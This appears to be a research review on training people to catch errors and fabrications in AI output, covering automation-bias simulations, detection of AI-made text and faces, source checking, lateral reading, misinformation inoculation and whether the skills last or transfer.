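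At the end of the session, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Both groups had received the same warning, so seeing the aid fail must have had an effect beyond that of the warning.

The early failure also made students check more thoroughly. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen it fail looked at 97% of the information needed to verify its correct diagnoses, while the others looked at 92%. The students who had seen the failure regained some trust in the aid over the session but kept checking more. This is encouraging, because useful practice should leave people with a habit of checking that lasts through a run of correct answers.

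Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the evidence they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little of it. Someone checking an AI summary could likewise glance at the right paragraph in the source and miss that it contradicts the summary. A course that rewards people for opening sources could therefore overstate what they have learned.

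This experiment built on one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, in which 24 people diagnosed faults in a similar simulation. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The researchers concluded that such training was a suitable way to reduce, though perhaps not eliminate, insufficient checking. With so few people, the size of the benefit is uncertain. An employer could create similar experiences by planting known errors in AI output, but whether practice with one kind of failure helps with another is a separate question.

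Telling people to check seems to help much less. *Automation*, Skitka's report on NASA-funded research, describes experiments in which students flew a simulated aircraft with help from a monitoring aid. In the first, students with the aid knew that it sometimes gave wrong directives and that their gauges and map were always accurate. They still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong directives. They guessed that the aid was correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so feedback on its error rate alone would have given them more reason to rely on it.

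The second experiment compared three kinds of training among 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's directives, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned that they had to verify, along with what commission and omission errors are and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

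| Training | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students may verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Students must verify, and learn about the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors clearly reduced how often students followed wrong directives. The second crew member made no detectable difference, and neither did the "Verify" prompt, so adding "please check this answer" to a chatbot is unlikely to accomplish much. Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong directives.

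The training didn't reduce omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, regardless of what they had learned, possibly because a person can check a wrong directive but has nothing to prompt a check when a directive is missing. Practice at finding false sentences may therefore not help a reader notice what a summary leaves out.

### Learning which cues to trust

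Experiments on recognising AI-made text and pictures show more directly how people learn cues, but they are only indirect evidence about catching fabrications. They may also overstate how much practice could help, because AI-made pictures often have visible flaws, while a false date looks just like a true one.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants tried to pick the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half of them, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right.

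People who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't and 50% expected from guessing. Every pair contained exactly one AI passage, so general suspicion cannot explain the difference. Accuracy rose during the session only for people who received feedback, so practice alone did not improve it.

Part of the improvement seems to have come from people relying less on a misleading cue. Without feedback, people did much better when they found the human passage easier to read than the other one, which suggests that they took readability as a sign of human writing. With feedback, their success depended much less on readability. A few people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because nothing had led them to question a mistaken rule.

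Feedback also made people's highest confidence ratings more reliable. People without feedback were right less than half the time when they gave the highest rating. People with feedback were right far more often at that rating, although average confidence was almost the same in both groups (4.2 and 4.3). The firmest conclusion is that feedback reduced misplaced confidence. Across all their answers, people with feedback tended to be right more often when they were more confident, but this tendency was not statistically significant.

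Training that mainly stops people from relying on a misleading cue can look more effective than it is. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of training, which showed them typical flaws in AI-made faces and had them judge ten faces with feedback. Among ordinary participants, an untrained group identified 31% of the AI faces and a separate trained group identified 51%. But d', a measure of how well people tell AI faces from real ones, was −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it, where zero is chance. The untrained group did worse than chance because AI faces looked more real to them than real faces did. The trained group no longer made that mistake but still couldn't tell the two apart.

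They had also become more likely to call any face fake, with c falling from 0.34 to almost 0. The same training raised d' from about 0 to 0.74 in super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces. The benefit of practice may therefore depend on abilities that people can't develop in five minutes of training.

Such training can make people doubt genuine material. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen, Seo and others in which training made people nearly 20 percentage points better at identifying AI faces but 5 points worse at identifying real ones. That is a clear improvement on a test with equal numbers of real and AI faces, but among 1,000 pictures of which 10 are fake, it would mean catching about two more fakes and wrongly flagging about 50 more real pictures.

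Training doesn't have to make people trust real pictures less. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short trainings in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. They found gains of up to 13 points on AI-made pictures without this loss of trust. One training consisted of ten rounds of practice with feedback and no explanation of what to look for. According to Kamali and colleagues, the most effective one showed people example pictures and pointed out the flaws. From feedback alone, people learn that they were wrong but not what they should have noticed, and they have little chance to work it out from ten pictures.

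Kamali and her co-authors tested a longer version of that approach on 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute lesson, and judged another 40. In the lesson, an expert showed them 50 AI-made pictures and seven real ones, and occasionally had them practice on new examples. The real pictures contained flaws from ordinary causes such as compression, so the analysts could learn that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake.

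The reported gains in accuracy from the lesson, 9 points overall and 14 points on real pictures, are probably wrong. Half of the analysts saw one set of pictures before the lesson and a second set after it, while the others saw the sets in reverse order. Accuracy rose by about 1 point in the first group and about 10 in the second, and the reported 9 points is the difference between those gains. Since both groups had the lesson, that difference mostly reflects one set being easier than the other.

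The average of the two gains, between 5 and 6 points, is a better estimate of the improvement. The same calculation gives accuracy gains of about 8 points on AI-made pictures and 3 on real ones. The researchers' signal detection analysis also averages the two groups, and shows d' rising by 0.36 with no significant change in bias. The analysts got better at telling the pictures apart without doubting more real photographs. The study had no group without the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from judging the first 40 pictures, although the Czech speakers who practised without feedback didn't improve.

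## Teaching people to verify against sources

Practice can teach an editor which dates to doubt, but she has to look up a date to find out whether a bridge opened in 1928. Checking a source takes longer than judging the sentence alone, but it can work even if the sentence is plausible and she knows nothing about bridges.

### How a check works

The University of Geneva's *Evaluating sources*, an online guide for students, has them start by isolating specific, searchable claims in an AI's answer and then check each one. The full procedure has five steps:

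1. Pick out the claims that a source could confirm or contradict.
2. Choose which of them to check.
3. Find a source that does not depend on the AI.
4. Compare the source with the exact claim.
5. Keep the claim, correct it, delete it or go on looking.

Suppose the editor's AI draft says the bridge opened in 1928 and cites a chapter by a historian named Harding in a book about northern bridges. She finds the book in a library catalogue, and Harding has written about bridges. But the table of contents doesn't list the chapter, because the AI invented it. If she had stopped after confirming that the author and the book exist, she would have accepted the citation. CSUN's *Evaluate GenAI output*, a university guide, shows the same fault in a ChatGPT reading list on *The Great Gatsby*, where the authors and books are real but the articles are invented.

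She asks the AI for another source, and it links to a local archive's page about the bridge. The link works, but the page gives 1928 as the year construction began, four years before the bridge opened, which contradicts the claim. Looking up titles would catch the invented cases that lawyers have filed, but someone has to read a real case to find out that an AI has misdescribed it.

### Where each step can fail

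Picking out the claims worth checking produces a long list. *The Decision to Verify* cites research on information-seeking conversations in which 88% of utterances contained such a claim. The list also doesn't include anything the answer omitted.

People then have to decide which answers to check, and many seem to do so out of habit. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six hard questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 consulted a source other than AI for every question, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more consulted such sources less. Participants checked somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but not detectably more often when the chatbot was wrong.

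The third step fails if the source isn't independent. A link from the same model may be broken or irrelevant, or may lead to the page the model misread. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite an evaluation in which AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. A page can also support a claim and be wrong itself, like the April Fool's joke about microscopic bees. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore tests whether the cited page supports each small statement in an assistant's answer and whether the page is credible.

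Asking the model to explain itself does not replace checking another source. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then had them try again with follow-up prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People changed their answers in only 3 of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8.

Even a person who opens a good source can compare it with the claim incorrectly or make the wrong decision about what to do. When ChatGPT was wrong and these participants checked its sources, they avoided the error seven times and accepted it four times.

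### When searching helps

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search results help people judge AI answers. Each of 560 people rated nine answers: three true, three slightly false and three grossly false. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search, which they could reword, and upload a screenshot of the results.

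| Average rating, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate) | True answers | Slightly false | Grossly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Whether people were given search results or searched for themselves, they rated false answers lower without rating true ones lower, so searching did more than make them suspicious. The gap between their ratings of true and slightly false answers grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with their own searches. Only their own searches raised their ratings of true answers. The two sets of results were about equally accurate, so Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when an AI uses it to confirm its own answer.

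Slightly false answers still scored well above the midpoint of the scale after a search. Conditions were also favourable, since about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer and people in the third group had to search.

The questions in *The Decision to Verify* were much less favourable to checking. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflicted or only partly fitted, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, but not detectably more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A second AI therefore seems to have been more useful for confirming right answers than for catching wrong ones.

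*The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online about false or misleading news made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. A course that only tells people to search may therefore fail on the claims they most need help with. The course also has to teach them which results to trust and how to search without putting the AI's answer in the query.

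### Sources that nobody opens

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time. Some responses came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search for themselves.

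| What came with Theta's answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources on their own made them accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, raising d' from about −0.3 to 0.15. d' started below zero because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

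The improvement was small, and one likely reason is that 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When people opened a link, they accepted 63% of wrong answers and 82% of right ones (d' of about 0.6). When they had links but ignored them, they accepted about three-quarters of each (d' of roughly zero). Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Getting people to open a source is only part of the problem, because those who did still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the links were relevant and tended to be accurate.

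Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The researchers didn't plan these contradictions, and there were only three, but the result suggests that many readers miss an error they could catch with simple division.

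Designers can make checking easier, or make it harder to avoid. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people, who each asked a supposed health chatbot one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people saw no verification tool, and others saw a warning icon, a button they could press to check the information, or a button they had to press to continue.

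McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice, and that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. People who chose to press the button may already have had doubts, which could explain part of the difference. Because every answer contained false information, the experiment can't show whether the tool would also have made people doubt true answers.

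People open sources far more often when the text is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Two documents for each claim were a click away in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The share who opened everything was 83% when the AI gave no explanation and between 55% and 57% when it did, so some people seem to rely on the explanation instead of checking. But the participants were taking part in a study about judging an AI, and someone with other work to finish would probably open fewer documents.

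### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI's claims. The 162 participants each reviewed 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were false. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw another AI's explanation of why each detail was right or, sometimes, wrong.

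Irons and colleagues report how often each group was accurate and how often it accepted the AI's answer. Together with the 30% error rate, those figures imply roughly the following:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| False answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| True answers wrongly rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
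| d' | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The AI explanation made people faster, but they missed more than half of the false answers. The ability to tell true answers from false ones (d') was similar in all three groups, so by these estimates the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either, so an employer who measured only accuracy and speed would choose the AI explanation. The three paragraphs worked well for simple details such as a location. For lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article, people with the full text tended to do best.

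An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), had similar results. When ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, people who read them were less accurate than both people who saw retrieved passages and people who saw no evidence.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

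The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. On those 280 sentences, people who saw only the search results and quotations judged 79.3% correctly when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could easily be chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right (86%), but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

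In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice and averaged 82.7% accuracy without help. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

People improved at checking, which is encouraging, but the study can't show that practice was the cause. Weaker raters may have dropped out. Raters also checked about 25 sentences per paid hour in the first round and only 13 in the later one, so they may have become more thorough rather than more skilled.

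### Lessons in lateral reading

Schools and universities were teaching people to check sources before chatbots became common. Lateral reading, a method based on how professional fact-checkers work, means leaving a page to see what others say about it instead of judging it by its appearance. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, describe three things students can do after leaving the page: see whether someone has already checked the claim, trace it to its original source, or find out more about the people making it.

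Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested such lessons in an urban school district. Teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course, and their students improved more than students in matched classes at judging whether online material was credible. Brodsky and colleagues also found gains among students in a college civics course, and *Lateral reading* (2021) found them in an online college course that students took in their own time.

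Most of these tests came at or near the end of the teaching, when students knew what their teachers wanted them to do. A 2019 trial by McGrew and colleagues gives better evidence of whether the habit lasts. University students had two 75-minute lessons and took a test five weeks later, and they were still more likely to have improved than students without the lessons. But five weeks is not long, and a test that asks students to evaluate a website reminds them to check it, a reminder they may not get when they read a chatbot's answer.

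Checking chatbot answers also takes a somewhat different skill. A student who doubts a website can look up the organisation behind it, but a chatbot's reputation is little help in judging whether a particular date is right. The student has to pick out the claim and find another source that covers it.

Teachers have begun to adapt lateral reading to chatbots. In Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then use the method to investigate a chatbot's claims. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson on applying it to answers from tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. These are lesson plans rather than trials, so they don't show whether students catch more fabrications afterwards. A good trial would record how many fabrications students caught, how many true claims they wrongly flagged, and how many minutes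 they spent.

### What checking costs

A check takes from half a minute to several minutes, depending mostly on whether the person has to find the source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 minutes when they did not. The raters who worked for Jain and colleagues had to research each sentence on the web, which took between 2.4 and 4.6 minutes per sentence, based on their hourly totals.

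If an AI draft saves a writer an hour, checking every claim takes longer than the time saved when the number of claims multiplied by the minutes per check exceeds 60.

| Type of check | Time per claim | Claims that use up an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant paragraphs supplied | 33 seconds | 109 |
| Full article supplied | 46 seconds | 79 |
| Web research, faster round | 2.4 minutes | 25 |
| Web research, slower round | 4.6 minutes | 13 |

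A short report can easily contain 25 factual claims. The hour saved also has to be a fair estimate. If the writer would have looked up every fact while writing the report herself, that hour includes research time, and checking the draft uses up some of it.

Checking everything may still be worthwhile if errors have serious consequences. If 5% of claims are false and each check takes four minutes, a person will spend an average of 80 minutes for each false claim they check. If they recognise only three-quarters of those false claims, the average rises to about 107 minutes for each one caught. A law firm would probably accept that. People spend far less time when a program can do the checking, as with computer-checked proofs, but most claims in a report can't be checked that way.

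The usual compromise is to check only the claims that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most damage. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this. They accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people who saw the AI's evidence. Several people rated each of these sentences, and the majority decided. The combined verdicts were 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

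That gain may not carry over to other work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgements over a wider range of tasks added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. Checking only doubtful claims also misses confident mistakes. Based on Jain and colleagues' figures, about 125 of the roughly 168 remaining wrong verdicts were on sentences the procedure never sent to a person.

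## Whether the skill transfers and lasts

Most researchers tested their trainees within an hour of training, on material much like what they had practised on, so the results don't show whether the skill lasts or transfers. For example, they don't show whether an editor who practised checking AI-drafted dates for bridges would do better than an untrained colleague a year later, on a tax law draft in which a newer model has invented a court case.

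### How a test can differ from the training

Psychologists have disagreed for a century about how readily people use a skill outside the situation in which they learned it. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that much of the disagreement arose because researchers meant different things by "far transfer". They proposed describing a test by how much it differs from the training in six respects: the subject, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or with others, and the medium, such as speech or writing.

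Subject and time apply directly to fabrications. The other four are loosely called the setting, which differs a good deal between a volunteer marking errors in a quiet room and a doctor getting through a full inbox. When people are trained to check AI output, the kind of error and the AI system can also differ. Inventing a court case is a different error from misstating the holding of a real one, and a new model may fail on different questions from the one it replaces.

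Barnett and Ceci also considered how much a person has to remember. Someone told to check ten answers only has to apply the skill, but at work they must first notice that an answer needs checking.

How well the skill transfers should also depend on what people learn. Suppose a model gives opening dates for 1,000 bridges, 300 of them minor local ones. It gets 100 dates wrong, 80 of them for minor bridges. An editor who has learned to reject every date for a minor bridge catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 24% of the correct dates, a d' of about 1.5. Her employer then switches to a model that gets 50 dates wrong, spread evenly across all the bridges. The same rule now catches 15 of the 50 errors and rejects 285 of the 950 correct dates. Both rates are 30%, so her d' falls to 0 even though she still remembers the rule.

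Looking up each date in a reliable reference book would work equally well on both models' errors, because it depends on the book being right, not on where the model tends to fail. A checking procedure should therefore transfer better than a cue. This is only a prediction, since no trial seems to have taught cues to one group and a procedure to another, then tested both groups on a different model. Even with a procedure, the editor may not know which references to trust on tax law, or may not think to start checking.

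### Training on one kind of failure

The most direct test of whether training carries over to a new kind of error is from 2008. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on a version of the spacecraft simulation that Reichenbach and colleagues also used. The automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested diagnoses.

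The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On a second day they learned to work with the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. Ten faults occurred during this practice. For half the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of them, and an experimenter told these students after each practice block how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid detected all ten.

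Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only told that failures might occur |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute with no alarm showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

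The training worked well on the failure it included but made no detectable difference to how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group.

Checking seems to have been useful, since students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But practice with missed alarms made students watch the gauges more closely between alarms without making them more thorough once an alarm had come with an explanation.

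An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had found the reverse. Practice with wrong diagnoses improved students' checking of diagnoses, but not their checking of the gauges while the aid was silent. That comparison was exploratory, and both samples were very small, so a modest spillover could have gone unnoticed. But Bahner and colleagues had predicted the pattern from the earlier result, so chance is a less likely explanation.

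They see some benefit in this, because an operator who stops trusting everything an aid does after one missed alarm has not learned what the aid is good at. They advise including failures of every function in the training, which for a chatbot would be a long list. If the result carries over, a lawyer who has practised on invented cases may look up every case in a memo without reading any of them closely enough to notice that one is misdescribed, or asking whether the memo left out a relevant case.

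The untrained students also caught up quickly. After overlooking one missed fault, they did about as well on the second as the students who had trained for it. They seem to have learned as much from a single failure on the job as the others did from practice. But an overlooked fault in the simulation soon pushed a reading out of range, which made the mistake visible, while a reader who accepts a false date may never find out it was wrong.

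How often people follow wrong advice evidently depends on many things besides training. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, give a figure of 21% for the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which only some of the students had seen wrong diagnoses beforehand. The 74% is therefore a poor guide to how often people usually follow wrong advice. Since the students practised and were tested with the same aid, in the same simulation, on the same day, the experiment tested only whether the skill transfers to a new kind of error.

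### Learning from an AI that checks for you

People might also learn the skill by seeing what an AI fact-checker looks for and then doing the same without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this at MIT with 67 adults over four weeks.

In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged at least four new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so people were learning from an unusually reliable teacher. (The paper counts 4,536 judgements in all, though 67 people on this schedule would have made only about 2,700.)

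People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot's help. When they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the drop came from fake items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points from one session to the next, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People were catching fewer fakes but raising about as many false alarms, so they had become worse at telling fake items from real ones.

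Another result from the same study counts against the conclusion that a month of AI help damages people's judgement. Before they talked to the chatbot in the last session, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 2. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop after the conversations came partly from short-term dependence or tiredness. The study had no control group judging the same news over the same month without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could also explain that drop.

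The more secure finding is that people were no better on their own after two sessions with an accurate fact-checking chatbot. Yet 18 of the 67 had gone from doubting the chatbot's help to trusting it, and one of them wrote in the last session that it had taught them to cross-check sources.

A chatbot might teach better if it asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. When the chatbot had asked guiding questions, people tended to do better afterwards on fakes they judged alone (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse during the conversation. But guiding questions correlated more strongly with how well people had done before the conversation (0.46), so the chatbot may simply have asked more of them to people who were already good at spotting fakes. The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, and with that many, some correlations will appear by chance.

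### How long training against misinformation lasts

Psychologists have much more experience following up with people after training against misinformation, particularly with a method called inoculation. People get a warning that someone may try to mislead them and see weakened examples of how it is done. In the best-known version, a browser game called *Bad News*, players build a following on a simulated social network by spreading misinformation.

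*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the benefits of training fade in five experiments with 11,759 people. One group read a text about a misleading petition on climate science, another played *Bad News*, and others watched a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some received a second dose, or booster, after about nine days. The table gives the difference from an untrained group in standard deviations.

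| | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in just over a week, even though people were tested on the same petition the text had warned them about. The video's effect was smaller to begin with but carried over to posts on many subjects, and about three-quarters of it remained after a month.

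Boosters helped less consistently than the paper's title implies. People who read the text twice did better after a month than people who read it once, but the difference was not significant. For the video, the most successful booster reviewed how to recognise manipulative language. A booster that only reminded people of the threat did little more than no booster. How much people remembered of the training predicted its lasting effect better than how motivated they felt, so a refresher on AI errors should probably repeat the content, not just the warning.

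### More skill or more suspicion

Some of the lasting effect may be general suspicion. In the game experiment, people rated how reliable misleading posts were, so a player who had come to distrust every post would have scored very well.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed data from five earlier papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*. It measured discrimination by the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more believable than a randomly chosen false one. Like d', the area under the curve measures discrimination, but it uses the whole rating scale instead of a single cut-off.

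Players' discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations. People who had played *Tetris* or done nothing improved by 0.09, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Suspicion rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among the others, a statistically significant difference.

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that the effects of *Bad News* last up to 13 weeks if players get regular reminders. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed an experiment that tested players after 1, 5 and 13 weeks, and found that players were more suspicious each time but no better at telling true news from false. In a second experiment, with no tests in between, the added suspicion had gone after nine weeks.

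Inoculation researchers have since replied with much more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which had covered only eight experiments with a game. A separate review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also found no sign of general distrust, as inoculated people rated misinformation less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information more credible (by 0.20).

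Lewandowsky and van der Linden, who co-wrote the 33-experiment reanalysis, have long worked on inoculation themselves, but the reanalysis used the kind of method critics had asked for and a far larger sample. The evidence now better supports the view that inoculation teaches people something about telling reliable news from unreliable news. That doesn't show that the ability lasts. Suspicion and the ability to discriminate may fade at different speeds, and researchers can't tell which one remains from a follow-up that measures only belief in false items.

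These findings are also hard to apply to chatbots, because inoculation teaches people to recognise manipulation, such as fear-mongering or talk of a cover-up, and an error like the wrong year for a bridge involves none of these tactics.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting the two fields with an experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They drew up a list of persuasion strategies from 214,646 fact-checked claims, mostly about politics, health and international affairs. They then recruited 749 American adults, some of whom read a briefing on the list, practised on three claims with feedback, and read a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Everyone judged 20 claims about recent events, 13 of them falsehoods written by GPT-4o.

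On average, the briefing did not significantly widen the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. On a seven-point scale, the gap grew by 0.42 points for unfamiliar topics, though the lower end of the margin of error was close to zero, and by only 0.04 points for familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same. If the result for unfamiliar topics holds up, it is encouraging, because people most need help with topics they know little about.

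But even with the briefing, people mentioned one of its strategies in only 4% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1% without the briefing. Guo and colleagues also had the model write falsehoods on purpose, and those may contain more of these strategies than accidental errors do.

### What nobody has tested

The table below shows how much the tests in the main studies differed from the training. It lists what each study tested, regardless of whether the training worked.

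| Study | What people learned | What the test involved | Longest delay | New subject? | New kind of error? | New AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | To expect missed alarms | Missed alarms and a wrong diagnosis | Same day | No | Yes | No |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | To expect wrong diagnoses | A wrong diagnosis | Same session | No | No | No |
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works and fails | ChatGPT's solutions to maths puzzles | Minutes | Partly | Partly | No |
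| Clerc and colleagues | To question prompts and answers | Science problems with a chatbot | Two days | Yes | No | Not controlled |
| Jones and colleagues | How reliable an adviser is | The same adviser's next argument | Same session | Mixed questions | No | No |
| Milička and colleagues | To recognise GPT-4o's writing | More of GPT-4o's writing | Same session | No | No | No |
| McGrew and colleagues | Lateral reading | Unfamiliar websites | Five weeks | Yes | No | No AI involved |
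| Maertens and colleagues (video) | To spot emotional manipulation | Social media posts | 29 days | Yes | No | No AI involved |
| Guo and colleagues | To spot persuasion strategies | False claims by GPT-4o | Minutes | Yes | No | No AI in the training |
| Rani and colleagues | Whatever they picked up from an AI fact-checker | New items without the AI | Two weeks | Yes | No | AI removed |

None of the studies in the table trained people on one AI system's errors and then tested them on another's, although people who use chatbots at work face that kind of change every few months. Only one study set out to test people on a different kind of error from the one they had trained on, and the training didn't carry over.

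The studies that tested people long after training were mostly about websites and social media. Among the courses on using a chatbot, the longest delay between training and test was two days, in the French workshop. That workshop is also the best example of testing people on a new subject, because the pupils had practised on topics deliberately unlike the science problems they later worked on. Their clearest gain, however, was in asking follow-up questions. The table leaves out the trial in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses, because it had no untrained group.

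Setting is another gap, because in nearly all of these studies people knew that someone was testing their judgement.

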